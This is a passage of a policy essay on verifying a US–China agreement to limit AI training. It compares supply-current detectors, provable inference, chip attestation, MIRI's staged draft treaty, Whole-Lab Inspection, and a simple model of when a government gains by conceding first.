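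A company could also cheat by training without recording it. Suppose a cluster can answer 100 million questions a day and its records, all of them true, show 60 million answers. The company could have used the other 40 percent of its capacity for training. The monitors need a way to account for all of the chips' time.

Measuring the current an AI chip draws might help. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of this current, using a coil that senses it from outside the cable, and trained a detector only on permitted work, meaning inference and idling. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, even when the operator disguised it with any of five methods. In continuous use, it detected all 188 episodes in which the chip switched between training and permitted inference, with a median delay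 of three seconds.

The detector also gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if the rate held across 10,000 chips, each with its own detector, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would probably have to look for patterns across many chips at once.

A more serious weakness is that the detector relies on an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trained a model during that recording, the detector could miss later training. Somebody therefore has to supervise the first recording, so even this method requires some access to the site at the start.

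Cryptography could remove the need for a sealed computer. Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data, and the other can confirm that the result is correct without seeing the data. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that the model produced a given answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

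The proofs still require a lot of computing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. That is a big improvement, since *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported in February that the best existing methods were thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Random sampling could already make the overhead tolerable. If a company proved one answer in 10,000, using 95 times the normal computing for each proof, its total computing would rise by about 1 percent. However, a proof that a model gave a certain answer doesn't show that the chips did nothing else.

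Some AI chips can also produce a signed report of the software they are running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that this feature offers limited protection against someone who can physically tamper with the machine, and that anyone relying on the report has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Beijing is unlikely to trust Nvidia to report what American data centers are doing. The workshop's organisers concluded that many of the methods discussed were not ready for large-scale use, and listed evidence about training, such as how much computing a run used, as a direction for future research.

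Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, points out that checks that only inference is running could support a pause on all training, whereas a ceiling that allows some training needs a harder kind of check to confirm how large each run is. So the tools closest to being ready suit the strictest limit. Governments would presumably find a moderate ceiling easier to accept, but the tools for it will take longer. An agreement could instead allow training only at a few heavily inspected sites and use the simpler checks everywhere else.

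Narrow checks would help the United States more than China because they would protect the weights and methods in American laboratories, the secrets Washington most wants to keep. China's main worry is that a chip count would expose its suppliers. Narrow checks don't remove the need for a count, because a tap on a declared cluster reveals nothing about an undeclared one. China could use cryptography to prove that the chips in its register added up to less than some total, but not that the register was complete.

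If talks collapsed after the taps were in place, each side could disconnect them. The other side would keep a list of the monitored sites and a long series of yes-or-no answers, much less than it would have learned from inspectors inside a laboratory.

### The stages of the 2025 draft agreement

The most detailed plan for reaching a limit in steps comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

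This ceiling is so low that the 10,000-chip cluster used earlier to illustrate the size of a run would reach it in under three days. The ceiling would stop China's best laboratories as well as American companies, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations by the draft's estimate. Beijing might prefer an equal ceiling that restrained only American companies.

The draft would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to operate in a monitored facility. At the same assumed speed, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not exceed the ceiling quickly.

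In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe a six-stage plan, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The table shows how information and limits enter the plan.

| Stage | Information and monitoring | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| One | Tracking of chips, limited declarations and early research on verification | Pledges to avoid certain uses of AI, including first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
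| Two | Yearly confidential disclosures covering hardware and the locations and capacities of data centers, plus advance notice of major training runs | No ceiling on training |
| Three | Tests of ways to check how chips are used | Negotiations on a ceiling |
| Four | Full monitoring | The ceiling and restrictions on AI research take effect |
| Five and Six | Monitoring continues | Limits adapt while researchers work out how to build superintelligence safely, and the world then puts the solutions into practice |

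In practice, this plan puts verification before limits on training. The early pledges restrict how governments use AI, but the ceiling on training begins only after two stages of disclosure and one of testing. China would have to disclose its data centers in Stage Two, while American companies could train at full speed until Stage Four.

If talks collapsed after Stage Two, Washington would know where China's data centers were and what hardware they used, without having given up any training. China would have the equivalent American list but could do less with it. Wallace made nearly the same complaint about the Baruch Plan in 1946. The plan looks better for China if it is completed, because the United States would then have given up its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. So the two countries would make their biggest concessions at different stages, even though matched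 steps are meant to make those concessions simultaneous.

The draft does cover a collapse after the limits begin. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to comply. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters. The Chinese regulator objected to Nvidia's chips partly because it feared they contained a remote shutdown function, though China might find switches easier to accept if both countries had them.

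Washington and Beijing have already taken a few steps like those in Stages One and Two, including agreeing on a channel for AI incidents and, by Bessent's account, reaching an understanding on military AI. But they have skipped the disclosures about chips and data centers, the parts of the early stages that would require China to give something up.

A better-matched plan would start some restraint earlier. For example, when China disclosed its total number of chips, the United States could promise that for six months no American company would start a training run larger than any it had already completed, and China would make the same promise. If either government was dissatisfied after six months, the promises would expire, and American companies would have lost at most half a year of growth in the size of their runs. Later steps could exchange more sensitive information, such as the regions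 where the chips are and eventually their exact sites, for longer or tighter limits.

This would reduce the loss from a collapse, although disclosed information can't be taken back when a promise expires. It would also force the two sides to decide what each concession was worth. There is no agreed way to compare six months of restraint in California with a list of data centers in Inner Mongolia, and the French formula of 1956 failed because nobody could turn the principle of balance into actual steps.

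The parties might do better starting with a few sites than with a complete national inventory. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of lessons from nuclear treaties for AI, recommends building an initial, incomplete system with enough authority and precedent that governments could quickly close its gaps once they had the political will. Each country might open one or two commercial clusters to monitors. That would be too few to verify a national limit, but inspectors would gain experience. Neither country would have to reveal how many chips it has.

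### Inspectors in the laboratories at once

AI Frontiers argues that governments don't have to wait for better technology. Its Whole-Lab Inspection plan would place inspectors inside leading AI companies, and it could start as soon as both governments wanted a slowdown, because the inspectors would use monitoring systems that the companies already operate. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, and log experiments and the jobs that staff send to the chips. Inspectors would have read-only access to these records and could use AI agents to search them for possible violations. They could also question employees and examine the hardware.

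This broad access would let inspectors enforce rules that no power meter could check, such as a limit on how long AI agents work without supervision. They could also see whether a company was using its largest jobs to develop more capable models. This matters because a ceiling on operations gets weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at their ceiling would, in about fifteen months, produce a model as capable as one that takes four times as much computing today.

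AI Frontiers concludes that an international slowdown is already technically possible and that the only obstacle is a lack of political will. It compares the arrangement to the inspections in which Americans and Russians visited each other's bases for decades to count nuclear warheads.

The nuclear precedent is closer to the narrow checks described above than to Whole-Lab Inspection. Under the nuclear reduction treaties, the host could cover its warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing how they were made. Inspectors also did not read the mail at the laboratories that designed the warheads, whereas Whole-Lab Inspection would let foreign officials read an AI lab's mail.

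The claim about political will is also partly circular. A government's willingness to accept inspectors depends on what secrets it expects them to learn, so the risk of losing secrets is one reason the will is missing. AI Frontiers replies that states can steal these secrets anyway. The leaks discussed earlier suggest that this is probably true of some secrets but not all. An inspector with legal access to every internal message would also learn faster than most spies.

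Much of that harm depends on whether the agreement survives. While both countries observe a strict limit, Chinese laboratories can't fully exploit the American training methods that inspectors have seen, because they aren't allowed to build the larger models. If the agreement collapses, they can start using all of those methods immediately. A collapse halfway through would therefore hurt the United States most under this proposal, since it would have lost months of training and revealed many of its methods. China would lose some secrets too, including details of the foreign partners that supply its computing.

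Inspectors inside known laboratories would not find a secret one elsewhere. AI Frontiers proposes looking for hidden projects by checking declared chips against chipmakers' records, but this would again require the chip count that Beijing has reason to resist.

AI Frontiers expects that a crisis might lead the United States to slow its own companies and then offer China mutual inspections. The leader would then be slowing down first, which it usually refuses to do. Vice President JD Vance gave the usual reason in an interview quoted in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too.

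Going first may hurt the leader less than Vance's answer implies. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. Lifland and colleagues' earlier plan, *AI 2040*, put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but they now think it may be good to start at home. Their argument works only while China is behind. Scher and colleagues guessed in late 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and the measured gap in public models is now about three months. Three months could be long enough to get the first inspectors into laboratories, if both governments treated the matter as an emergency.

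Whole-Lab Inspection is therefore most plausible as a temporary measure after a frightening incident. AI Frontiers itself expects a slowdown to give the two countries time to develop more sophisticated checks. An agreement could set a date for replacing most of the inspectors with narrower monitoring, though the inspectors would already have seen a lot of the labs' work by then.

### Would better tools settle anything?

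The main objection to relying on better verification tools is that they can't settle the two countries' disagreement over who gives something up first. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept an agreement that keeps China permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. If so, China would reject a freeze at current levels even if both sides could verify it perfectly. A leader that doesn't want limits could also use unfinished tools as an excuse for delay. Tsarapkin made a similar accusation when he said the West was discussing mothballs while the bear was still alive.

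Tools can still affect the dispute by reducing what the first mover loses. Suppose a government would gain B from a completed agreement and would lose L if the talks collapsed after it had made the first concession. If p is the chance of a collapse, going first is worthwhile when:

(1 − p) × B > p × L

In other words, p must be below B ÷ (B + L). With invented values of 10 for B and 30 for L, a government should go first only if it thinks the chance of collapse is under 25 percent. If narrow checks reduced L to 5, it could accept a chance of up to 67 percent, without either government having to trust the other more.

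For China, L is mostly the value of the information it discloses, so early verification would be less dangerous if checks returned only a yes or no. For the United States, L includes the training it gives up while waiting for proof that China has done the same. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. If engineers could install reliable monitors within weeks, the leader would have to restrain itself without that confidence for much less time than if they first needed several years to invent them.

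Better tools could also make the limit itself less disruptive. In a blog post, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues that if governments agreed to halt training now, they would most likely have to close data centers and depend on inspectors and satellites, because the technical checks aren't ready. Verification tools would let the data centers reopen to run existing models. If so, early research would let either government give up less when it begins a pause, because its companies could keep serving customers.

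Under the formula, the reply fails if B is zero or negative, as it could be for a laggard that expected to catch up and was offered only a freeze. Better tools can reduce L, and they can raise B somewhat by making a completed agreement more reliable, but no reduction in L would persuade such a laggard to go first. Washington would have to offer better terms, such as a common ceiling with room for China to grow or an easing of export controls.
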